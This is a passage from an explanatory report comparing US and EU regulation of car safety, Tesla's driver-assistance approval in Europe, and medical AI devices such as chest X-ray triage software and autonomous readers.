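| US, front and side | 0.035 | 0.023 | −0.012 | −0.051 to 0.027 |
| EU, front and side | 0.065 | 0.052 | −0.013 | −0.084 to 0.059 |
| US, rollover | 0.071 | 0.128 | 0.057 | −0.064 to 0.179 |
| EU, rollover | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.037 | −0.055 to 0.128 |

A risk of 0.035 means that 3.5 out of every 100 occupants in these crashes would be seriously or fatally injured. EU cars have the lower estimated risk in front and side crashes, and American cars have the lower estimated risk in rollovers. But all four intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no difference or with the opposite ranking. The intervals are wide because each model's predictions are uncertain, and subtracting one prediction from the other combines both uncertainties. In American front and side crashes, for example,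 the standard deviation of the difference is 0.020, larger than the difference itself. Converting five sets of records to common definitions added uncertainty that the researchers could not measure.

The results are in the same direction on both continents, but they don't independently confirm each other because the same two models produced both sets of predictions.

Even if the differences are real, crash rules may not have caused them. Rules set a minimum, and buyers in one region may choose cars that exceed it by a wider margin. Consumer crash ratings also influence design, and the American and European rating programmes emphasise different things. Flannagan and colleagues suggest further research on whether American SUVs and pickup trucks, differences in roads, or electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, affected the results. The results also provide little evidence about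 the original airbags, because nearly all American makers had weakened theirs before 2003.

The team's longer report, *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (2015), also compared parts that help drivers avoid crashes. European driver-side mirrors did more to reduce the risk of lane-change crashes, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry group, sponsored the research.

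### Mutual recognition of car standards

Under mutual recognition, each side would accept cars approved under the other's rules. A carmaker could then sell one design in both markets without testing it twice, and regulators would not have to negotiate a common version of every rule. The EU and the United States already do this to some degree for aircraft.

Flannagan and colleagues tested whether the two sets of cars were similar enough to justify it. They estimated the probability that the difference in risk is smaller than 0.02 in either direction, rather than using the usual significance tests, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The probability was 59 per cent for front and side crashes in the United States and 39 per cent for those in Europe, but only 17 per cent for American rollovers and 25 per cent for European ones. The researchers chose 0.02 arbitrarily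 and said that negotiators should decide how much difference to tolerate. The margin is generous, at more than half the predicted risk for American cars in American front and side crashes, and a stricter one would give lower probabilities.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the cars are equally safe, or that either side's cars are clearly worse overall. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. The study left out children under 13, the group that the original American airbags harmed most, and had too little data on pedestrians and cyclists. A regulator considering mutual recognition would need to check these groups separately, and to check whether a foreign car's safety depends on local habits, as the Holden's depended on seat belt use. Past crash records would be even less useful for driving software, because makers keep changing it.

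Another obstacle is that Europe uses type approval while the United States uses self-certification. To recognise American cars, the EU would have to accept a maker's declaration where it now requires an authority's approval.

In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Law360's *EU Parliament Approves Trade Deal With US* reports that the European Parliament approved legislation in June 2026 to implement the wider deal, which is based on tariff cuts. Tariff cuts don't make an imported car lawful to sell, and it is unclear how far the two sides have got on standards.

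## Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla has been developing its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since 2020. By early 2026, drivers in North America, Australia and South Korea could use it, but no European country allowed it. The main obstacle was UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. Tesla asked for exemptions from the parts of the regulation that it said its software couldn't meet, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave the system its first European approval in April 2026. Tesla has since changed the European version several times to satisfy governments that objected.

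### What UN Regulation 171 requires

EU countries use Regulation 171 for type approval, but the United States doesn't apply it. The regulation relies on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, so many of its requirements concern what the driver is doing. In June 2026, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), carmakers could already sell systems that steered the car while the driver's hands stayed on the wheel, and regulators could approve hands-off systems for motorways, both without an exemption. Tesla wanted to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on other roads too, while the system started lane changes, turns and overtaking on its own.

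Under the EU's Article 39 procedure, a national authority can approve new technology that doesn't meet existing requirements if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those requirements would make it. According to RDW, Ford had already obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

Amendments to Regulation 171 will soon expand what driver-assistance systems may do. ETSC, a European road safety group, opposes parts of that expansion because it has serious concerns about hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself. ETSC also wrote in a letter to RDW that Tesla's functions appear to go beyond even the amended regulation (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026).

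### Tesla's argument that the regulation does not fit a neural network

Conventional driver-assistance software consists of separate programs, such as one that keeps the car in its lane and another that changes lanes. Tesla instead trains a neural network on recordings of good human driving to handle the whole task, from camera images to the car's path. Engineers call this an end-to-end system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence published to support the company's application, argues that the network chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization" and is therefore incompatible with deterministic rules. Tesla also objects that the regulation prevents the car from taking safe actions it has learned and makes the system less comfortable and useful.

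The first argument is too broad, because a regulation can set a fixed limit on what a car does without specifying how its software decides. An inspector can measure how hard a car corners whether a neural network or a hand-written program chose the path. A carmaker can also add a conventional program that checks the network's path against the limit before the car follows it.

Tesla has a better case in two narrower situations. First, a fixed limit might stop the car from taking the safest action, such as swerving hard around a child. Second, some requirements assume that the software has separate parts. If a rule requires the lane-change function to switch off under certain conditions, it is unclear what a company should switch off when one network does everything. Traficom, which had no stake in Tesla's argument, agreed that some of the exemptions were necessary because the law doesn't fully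 apply to an end-to-end system.

Tesla requested five exemptions.

| What Tesla wanted the car to do | Evidence Tesla gave |
|---|---|
| On highways, start manoeuvres itself without asking for hands on the wheel, if it can watch the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manually driven Teslas |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
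| Start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive or has just had a warning | A warning came in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of lane changes |
| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55% to 75% fewer events with sideways acceleration of at least 3 m/s² |
| Exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match traffic | In 98% of high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of nearby traffic |

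The first three exemptions mostly concern the driver's role. A company with hand-written driving software could want the same exemptions, because customers like to rest their hands and dislike confirming each lane change. The fourth exemption fits Tesla's argument best. The network rarely exceeds the cornering limit, but a fixed limit allows no exceptions, and a network trained to imitate people can't guarantee that it will always stay within the limit. Tesla would have to enforce the limit with a separate program and accept that the car might sometimes take a worse path.

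The third exemption is the hardest to justify with the evidence in the table. The car started about 13 million of 513 million lane changes in North America within seven seconds of a warning to the driver, though Tesla considers this share, 2.5 per cent, a sign that drivers are very attentive. Blocking all such lane changes could also be dangerous, for instance if the car's lane was about to end. A narrower exemption could have allowed them in those cases and still blocked optional ones, such as passing a slower car.

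Other experts worry about how well drivers can take over. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicle technology, told WardsAuto that the American version can drive for so long without trouble that people get a false sense of security and then find it difficult to step in when needed. Traficom pointed out that drivers with their hands off the wheel must first put them back on it, while the wheel may be turning and they still have to watch the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip.

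### How much Tesla's safety figures show

Most of Tesla's evidence comes from North America, where customers drove 1.9 billion miles with the system in 2025. Tesla compares their collision rate with that of customers who drove its cars manually, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. With the system on, the rate of major collisions was 69 per cent lower on main roads, 50 per cent lower on busier town streets and 40 per cent lower on minor local roads.

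Tesla compared each type of road separately because customers use the system more on highways, which account for 63 per cent of the miles driven with it and 46 per cent of those driven manually. But it could not adjust for congestion, weather, time of day or how complicated the traffic was. If drivers turn the system off in snow or at confusing junctions, the manual figures include more of the dangerous miles and the system looks safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges this problem and describes its results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". In the same document, however, it presents them as evidence that the system is at least as safe as the regulation requires.

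Tesla also reports that the rate of major collisions was 71 to 90 per cent lower than in its cars without active safety features. Those cars are mainly early versions of the Model S and Model X. Their age and lack of emergency braking could explain much of the difference, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the driving software.

Even an unbiased American estimate would be weak evidence about Europe. RDW considers the two versions not comparable, and Tesla's figures on driver attention come from its North American monitoring system. The collision figures also measure how well the software and a supervising driver perform together, so they could change if a different version made drivers more or less attentive.

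The European evidence is more relevant, but there is much less of it. Tesla's own test fleet drove about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. With so few miles, the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 265,000 miles (the 95 per cent upper bound). Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year takes 22 years to cover 265,000 miles, so the test cannot show that the system is safer than an ordinary driver. Tesla also ran over 230,000 tests of individual situations, such as crossings and traffic lights, in six European cities, and the car passed more than 99 per cent of them. It failed about 77 of 6,974 roundabout tests, although Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical.

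RDW supplemented Tesla's evidence with its own tests. In June 2026, it said that it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours testing, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of European driving, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. This comparison avoids the differences between American and European software, but test cars may not show how ordinary customers will behave after months of using the system. RDW has not published the full analysis, and says it can't always disclose details because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information.

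That month, Reuters reported that Tesla had given the Dutch and Swedish authorities its own published safety statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to reopen the approval. He accepted that people could doubt Tesla's claim but said the claim had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). If so, the researchers' criticism undermines Tesla's marketing more than the Dutch decision.

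RDW's description of the system became more cautious. In April, RDW said the system was safer than other driver-assistance systems because it strictly monitored the driver, but in June it described the system as "at least as safe". The second wording is closer to what Article 39 requires. By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands, and RDW said there had been no relevant incidents. RDW also required Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year.

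### From a Dutch approval to an EU vote

RDW's approval of 10 April 2026 applied only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could choose whether to recognise it, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026). Sterling's *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* reports that Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by June. In October, Latvia became the tenth EU country to allow the system.

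EU-wide approval requires a vote in a committee of member states, where at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. Small countries could quickly allow the system on their own roads, but Tesla needed support from some large countries to reach the population threshold.

One of the main objections concerned speed. The version that RDW approved in April let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit, so the car could drive at up to 120 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit. The setting was a maximum, and the car still adapted its speed to the situation. According to Traficom, Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads speed limits, and that a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom accepted that drivers need some flexibility but noted that the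 margin also allowed deliberate speeding, and it expected many people to use the system that way because speeding is very common in Finland. *Finland may approve Tesla FSD Supervised before EU's October vote, Traficom says* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Sweden and Norway had also raised concerns about the margin.

Tesla examined 708 samples of European driving in which the car exceeded the detected limit, and found that the car almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This shows that the software follows traffic, but the Nordic authorities were also worried about the speed of that traffic, so the evidence doesn't resolve this objection.

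Traficom had other concerns specific to Finnish roads. Highway speed limits in Finland generally range from 60 to 100 km/h, and bends and hills often block the view. Tesla's manual says that the system doesn't work optimally on roads with sharp curves, yet the software may overtake on them. Finnish roads are also slippery in winter, so Traficom examined whether a driver could regain control if the car suddenly became unstable.

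Objections also came from outside the Nordic countries. In September, ETSC asked governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the speed margin is unlawful. Germany would vote for the system if Tesla renamed it and cut the margin to 10 per cent, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. France initially opposed the system, then decided to run its own tests.

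The committee met twice without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee then moved its December meeting from the 1st to the 15th. On 4 December, France's transport minister announced that France would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that a rejection would invalidate the approvals nearly a dozen countries have already given.

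### What Tesla changed for Europe

Tesla met both of Germany's conditions. In October it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving on its European websites. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) links the change to years of criticism that Tesla had marketed the system as fully self-driving. RDW later approved the new name for the car's display and manual. In early November it also approved the lower speed margin, which now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are off by default.

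Finland recognised the Dutch approval about a week later. Kaleva's *Tesla-autoilijat pääsevät testaamaan avustetun ajon järjestelmää Suomessa* (2026) reports that it did so after Tesla had changed the system. San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026) reports that RDW approved further limits on 16 November, including the hands-on rule above 130 km/h. Few European countries allow higher speeds, so this rule would matter most on German motorways without a speed limit. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring.

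The American version now has driving modes from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", according to Tesla's release notes, which the website Tessie lists under *Version 2025.32.8.20*. Drivers choose a mode instead of an exact speed margin, and more assertive modes allow higher maximum speeds. European regulators describe a margin that the driver sets as a percentage, which suggests that the European version doesn't use the American modes to control speed, although the regulators don't say so directly.

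All known changes since April are edge changes. The speed margin and the hands-on rule are fixed limits around the neural network, and Tesla can deliver them in an ordinary software update. RDW concluded that the early November changes wouldn't affect how the system works or how the car drives, and it did not change the approval document. These limits also weaken Tesla's argument that its network is incompatible with deterministic rules, since a 10 per cent cap is such a rule.

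RDW has not said whether the European version also has a different core. Even if Tesla trained a separate network for Europe, Regulation 171 might not be the reason. European roads have different signs, more roundabouts and different traffic laws, so Tesla might have needed more European training data even under American approval rules.

Tesla's separate American and European speed settings fit the earlier model of when companies build variants, because a second setting costs very little and many American customers presumably like to drive faster. But within Europe, Tesla did not make a separate version for each government. RDW passed the November changes on to the nine other EU countries using its approval, including those that had accepted the 50 per cent margin. Demands from Germany and other sceptical countries therefore changed the car for drivers in Belgium and Estonia too.

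### Whether the rule changed to fit the design

Both the rule and the design changed. Europe accepted an end-to-end neural network and let drivers take their hands off the wheel where Regulation 171 required them to hold it. Tesla kept the most expensive part of its design but accepted limits on speed, stricter monitoring and a new name. These changes were cheap to make and addressed some of European governments' main safety concerns.

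The concessions by European regulators could also last longer. According to Traficom, if the EU authorises the exemption, the European Commission must then adapt the general law to the new technology. This would take about two years, after which every carmaker could use the technology, so one company's design would determine what its competitors may sell.

This is partly how Article 39 should work. Without exemptions, the law would favour technology already known when officials wrote the rules, and a safer design could stay illegal for years. But regulators might generalise too much from one company's system. RDW's safety assessment depends heavily on how Tesla's system monitors drivers, and a competitor could combine hands-off driving with worse monitoring. The general law would also need to set monitoring requirements, or it would permit hands-off driving without the safeguard that justified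 the exemption.

Before April 2026, Regulation 171 mainly delayed the system in Europe while Americans used it, which was a temporary withdrawal in the terms used earlier. Whether this protected Europeans or denied them a safer car depends on how the software affects crashes, which remains uncertain from the observational data. The delay did give RDW time to test the system and other governments the chance to demand changes. Jakobi reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes before it approves the system across the EU.

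### The UN framework for cars without a driver

Tesla's system counts as driver assistance because Tesla makes the driver responsible for watching the road. The company points out that the standard classification of driving automation bases the level on what the maker intends the system to do, not on how capable it is. A carmaker can therefore influence which rules apply. If it requires a driver to supervise, it must satisfy Regulation 171 or get an exemption. Selling the same software as a driverless system requires a different approval and probably brings different liability after a crash.

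In June 2026, the UN adopted a framework for these driverless systems. Regulation 171 can require a driver to hold the wheel or watch the road, but a framework for driverless cars must ensure the car is safe without a driver's help. The UN framework does this mainly by regulating how the company develops and monitors its cars. The company must produce a safety case and have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks while it designs, tests and updates the software. After launch, it must monitor its cars so that it and the authorities can find problems the tests missed.

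A framework based on safety cases suits neural networks better than Regulation 171 does. A company can make a safety case for an end-to-end network, separate hand-written programs or a mixture of both. One company might rely on cameras and another on cameras and laser sensors. But this freedom makes the assessors' work harder. They can check in a few minutes whether a driver is holding the wheel, while a safety case may run to thousands of pages and depend on simulations that only the company can run.

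The UN adopted the same requirements in two legal forms because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for type approval, and the countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. The matching global technical regulation also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. It applies in a country only once the government writes it into national law, and each government can decide how to check compliance. A government that votes for a global technical regulation must start this process but can end it without adopting the rules.

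The framework makes conflicting rules less likely, since a company can prepare one safety case for both kinds of country, but at least three sources of divergence remain.

The first difference is who decides whether a safety case is good enough. Suppose a company has tested its robotaxi thoroughly in daylight but has little data on cyclists at night. Under type approval, an authority could demand more tests or allow the car to operate only by day. Under self-certification, the company could judge the evidence sufficient and launch, and the authority might step in only after a crash. The company would then release different variants in the two countries, or the same variant at different times, even though the written requirements were the same.

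Second, the requirements don't replace national traffic laws. A car that may turn right at a red light in most American states has to wait in Germany unless a sign permits the turn. A developer could handle this with a setting based on the car's location, or train the network on local driving. The informal habits of other drivers are harder to capture in a setting, because nobody has written them all down. These habits could lead to core changes even if every government used the same safety requirements.

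Finally, governments may adopt the framework at different times or not at all. Traficom expects that self-driving cars could appear on Finnish roads as early as 2028. If the United States kept its own rules, companies could still use a UN safety case there unless those rules required something incompatible with it. But they would have less reason to prepare one for cars they sell only in the United States.

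Tesla's experience in Europe suggests that differences in judgement will mostly lead to delays and to changes in the limits and monitoring around a driving network, rather than in the network itself. All the EU governments assessed the same Dutch approval under the same law, yet some accepted a 50 per cent speed margin within weeks and others insisted on 10 per cent. Authorities will probably disagree at least as much about a safety case, which requires more judgement than a speed limit. Companies will usually find it cheaper to settle such disagreements by lowering the speed, reducing the operating area or adding monitoring than by training another network. But they might have to train another if an authority rejected the way the first was trained, since these measures would then not be enough.

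## Medical AI

Most medical AI needs approval before sale in both the United States and Europe, whereas cars need it only in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices itself, usually through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation leaves most reviews to notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to assess products.

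Both systems approve a device for a stated use, and a company can seek approval for different uses in different countries. The same algorithm may therefore highlight a suspicious area for a doctor in one country and only reorder a doctor's queue in another.

### Whether a device may change after approval

A company can improve a neural network that reads X-rays by retraining it on more images, but the new version might do worse for some patients. American companies must normally return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for certain changes in advance.

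The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain. A company could use one if, for example, it sells software that detects collapsed lungs and expects to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine.

1. The company describes the change. It names the new machine and states what performance it expects, for example that the software will still catch at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs.
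2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The test images must be new to the algorithm and should generally come from different hospitals than the training images.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks, such as whether better results on the new machine could mean worse results on old ones.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises the plan, the plan becomes part of the authorised device.
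5. The company retrains the software and runs the tests. If the update passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, releasing it anyway would generally be illegal.

The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. It isn't binding, and companies can propose another approach that satisfies the law. The federal regulations, as listed by CustomsMobile, now include a class of imaging software defined partly by having a change control plan.

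As a safeguard, a competitor that uses such a device as the comparison for its own 510(k) must use the version from before any changes under the plan, so the baseline is always a version that the FDA has reviewed.

The EU handles the same update differently. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the company must tell its notified body about a planned substantial change, and the notified body decides whether to assess the device again. The AI Act has a provision closer to the American plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the company specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment under the Act. But this provision won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and it doesn't remove the separate duty under device law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and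 of the Council* (2025) would also add advance change plans to device law.

For now, hospitals in Boston might get the retrained software months before hospitals in Berlin. The difference is in timing rather than design, since one network can satisfy both sets of rules. The company can run two versions for a while or delay the American update until the European one is ready.

Change control plans also encourage engineers to pursue small, predictable updates. A company can easily set a pass mark for retraining the same network on images from a new machine, but it would struggle to set one for a kind of network that nobody has designed yet.

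### What the software may show on an image

The FDA sorts radiology software into categories according to how it helps the doctor.

| Category | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alert doctors to a possibly urgent case, or move it up the queue |
| Detection | Highlight areas of an image that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis of suspected cancer | Describe how suspicious a lesion looks |
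| Detection and diagnosis | Find lesions and describe them |

Triage software has the tightest limits. According to the regulation on FindLaw, it doesn't "mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location in the original image". It also doesn't remove cases from the queue, so a doctor still reads every image in the usual way. Some triage products may show a small, unannotated preview of the image, but not for diagnosis. According to the clearance described in Innolitics' *Radify Triage*, another chest X-ray product also doesn't flag a condition as absent. Such a flag might lead a doctor to read the image less carefully.

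American companies can sell software that highlights parts of medical images if it qualifies for another category. RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from a handbook by a professional society for regulatory staff, gives the example of Chest-CAD, which identifies, categorises and highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays. The FDA made this route easier for some products in January 2020, when it moved several kinds of detection software, including software for breast cancer and lung nodules, from its highest risk class to the middle one (*Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, 2020). This allowed companies to use the 510(k) procedure.

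The categories still affect design because they require different evidence. A company selling triage software has to show that the software picks out the right cases quickly enough to help. A company selling detection software has to show that doctors read images better with it, which usually means recruiting radiologists to read hundreds of cases with and without the software. A detection company that wants to sell soon can switch off the highlighting and apply as triage software first.

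### Annalise's chest X-ray software in two versions

Annalise, an Australian company now called Harrison.ai, sells a chest X-ray product that differs in this way. The American column below is based on the indications for use in an April 2025 FDA clearance, as reproduced by Innolitics. The other column is based on the company's descriptions of the full product, which it sells in Australia and Europe.

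| Function | United States | Australia and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on a chest X-ray | 5 | Up to 124 |
| Helps put urgent cases first | Yes | Yes |
| Marks where a finding is | No | Yes, for many findings |
| Shows how likely a finding is | No, it only notifies doctors of suspected findings | Yes |
| Doctor still reads the image | Yes | Yes |

The five American findings are fluid around the lungs, free air in the abdomen, a collapsed lung, a more dangerous type of collapse in which pressure builds up in the chest, and spinal fractures. Most are urgent, which suits a product that reorders a queue. Many of the other findings in the full version, such as a badly healed rib, would give a doctor little reason to look at the image sooner.

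The difference persisted when the FDA (2026) cleared a newer version of the software in March 2026, again as triage software. The FDA clearance for Annalise's American brain-scan product includes the same restriction on directing attention to parts of an image.

None of these limits requires a different neural network. The company could run the same network in every country and hide the outputs that the FDA hasn't cleared, which would be an edge change. It might also have tuned the American version separately, for example by choosing a different threshold for raising an alert. The company had to test its American claims one by one. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that, in a test on 589 X-rays, an earlier version for spinal fractures detected 89.3 per cent of the fractures and correctly identified 89.0 per cent of the X-rays without a fracture.

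American doctors may be missing useful help because they don't have Annalise's full model. In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray interpretation by radiologists*, Seah, Tang, Buchlak and colleagues (2021) had 20 radiologists read 2,568 cases with and without the full model, which then covered 127 findings. With the model, their average accuracy rose from 0.713 to 0.808, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Annalise funded the study, which used old images and so cannot establish that patients did better. The study also tested the whole display at once, so it cannot separate the effect of listing findings from the effect of highlighting them. The list might account for most of the benefit, in which case the American ban on highlighting matters less than the missing 119 findings.

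The FDA has reason to be cautious about highlighting, because a doctor who sees one area highlighted may look less carefully at the rest of the image. If the software finds a collapsed lung but misses a small tumour, highlighting the lung could make the doctor more likely to miss the tumour too. Triage avoids most of this danger but can still delay cases by wrongly leaving them at the back of the queue.

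### Whether a doctor must look

The FDA allows some software to give a result without a doctor reading the image. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. The product is also available in Europe.

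*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested diagnostic software on 900 people at ten American clinics. The software caught 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. It missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, but this can still be an improvement if many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

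The Lithuanian company Oxipit got European approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal. It passes every other X-ray to a radiologist. Unlike the eye screener, ChestLink replaces a reading that a specialist would otherwise have done, so it can miss disease that the specialist would have caught.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It classed 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1 per cent) as abnormal, compared with 72 per cent in the radiologists' original reports. But the software was so cautious that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which would have saved radiologists about 8 per cent of their reading.

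These figures also mean that 10 of the 130 X-rays ChestLink cleared were abnormal. Only one of the ten had a critical abnormality. The share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal would probably be lower in a hospital with healthier patients, because more of its X-rays would be normal. The software compared favourably with radiologists, but the researchers worked from stored images and didn't follow what happened to patients.

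Oxipit couldn't sell ChestLink as triage software in the United States, because that category requires a doctor to read every case. It would need another route, such as the one IDx-DR used, De Novo, which is the FDA's procedure for new kinds of low-risk or moderate-risk device. American law therefore doesn't ban autonomous reading, and the rules don't conflict here.

A company could also sell the same algorithm in both markets and change only what happens after it classifies an X-ray as normal. In Europe the software would send out a report, and in the United States it would leave the image in the radiologist's queue. This difference takes only a minor change to the code, but the European version removes the radiologist's check and changes who might be liable for a missed tumour. It also makes the threshold for classifying an X-ray as normal much more important, because no radiologist would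 catch an error. The AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems will add another condition in the EU, though it doesn't say that a doctor must look at every image.

### The American exemption for recommendations that doctors can check

Some software for doctors needs no FDA review at all. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

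- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes every radiology product described above, however well it explains its results.

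A program that recommends an antibiotic may be exempt from FDA review if it also shows the guideline it applied, the patient's allergies and the kidney test that ruled out an alternative, because a doctor can then check its reasoning. If it shows only the name of the drug, the company needs FDA review. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) widened the exemption in practice. In 2022 the agency had said that software giving a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, was a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

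A company can avoid the cost and delay of a review by providing explanations that a doctor can follow, but these may not describe how the software reached its answer. A developer could have a language model pick an antibiotic and then write a plausible justification with references. The doctor could check the references but might not discover that the model had relied on something else, such as which drug was most common in its training data. Adding such a justification is an edge change, whereas building a model whose actual reasoning people can inspect might require a core change.

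There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because a doctor doesn't need to know how the model works to notice that its recommendation fails to account for an allergy. But a busy doctor may accept it without reading the explanation, and then neither the doctor nor the FDA has checked the recommendation. The exemption also treats an opaque program with excellent test results more strictly than a transparent program that nobody has tested.

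EU device law has no equivalent exemption. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally a medical device there, whether or not a doctor can review its reasoning. The antibiotic program could therefore be on sale in the United States without review while a notified body was still assessing it in Europe. A company selling in both markets would probably keep the explanation in both versions, because the company would already have built it and European doctors would find it useful too.

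### Studies of devices authorised in both markets

*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe (2015–20)* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) is the most direct comparison of AI devices. It identified 222 devices authorised in the United States and 240 in Europe. Of these, 124 were authorised in both, a little over half of each group. Europe authorised 80 of the 124 first.

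The overlap is a rough guide because Europe had no complete public register of approved devices, so the researchers collected the European cases from other sources. A device may also be missing from one list because its company never tried to sell in that market. The count also does not separate identical products from variants such as Annalise's.

The study compared approvals and did not measure harm to patients. Evidence on safety comes from older work on other devices. *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27 per cent of the devices that Europe approved first or that never reached the American market, compared with 14 per cent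 of those that the United States approved first. After adjustment for other differences, the rate was 2.9 times as high in the first group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This suggests that earlier access can come with greater risk to patients, but it is weak evidence about AI today. The devices were mostly physical, such as implants, and Europe has since replaced its device law with the stricter Medical Device Regulation. A company can also fix faulty software with an update, while a faulty hip implant may require surgery. But one bad update can reach every hospital that uses the software.

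### The EU's unfinished changes to its device law

European developers don't yet know which AI rules their devices will have to meet. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, explains that AI devices would still fall within the Act but would no longer have to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission could add specific requirements later.

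Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected when committees of the European Parliament backed a similar change in a separate bill. The group, which campaigns on access to medicines, argued that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful duties attached to it. The law firm Hogan Lovells disagreed that the Commission's proposal amounts to deregulation. Device law would still require risk management and clinical evidence, so patients would keep some protection. But the AI Act is more specific about training data, automatic logs and human oversight, the requirements most likely to change how engineers build a system.

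Negotiators on the separate bill that postponed the high-risk rules agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices under those rules, and the European Parliament approved the deal in June. The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted a single set of requirements within device law and said it would now pursue this through the Commission's proposal. Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

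RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text in its vote on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and certification companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose work if the EU required fewer checks, but doctors, who have no such interest, have raised similar concerns.

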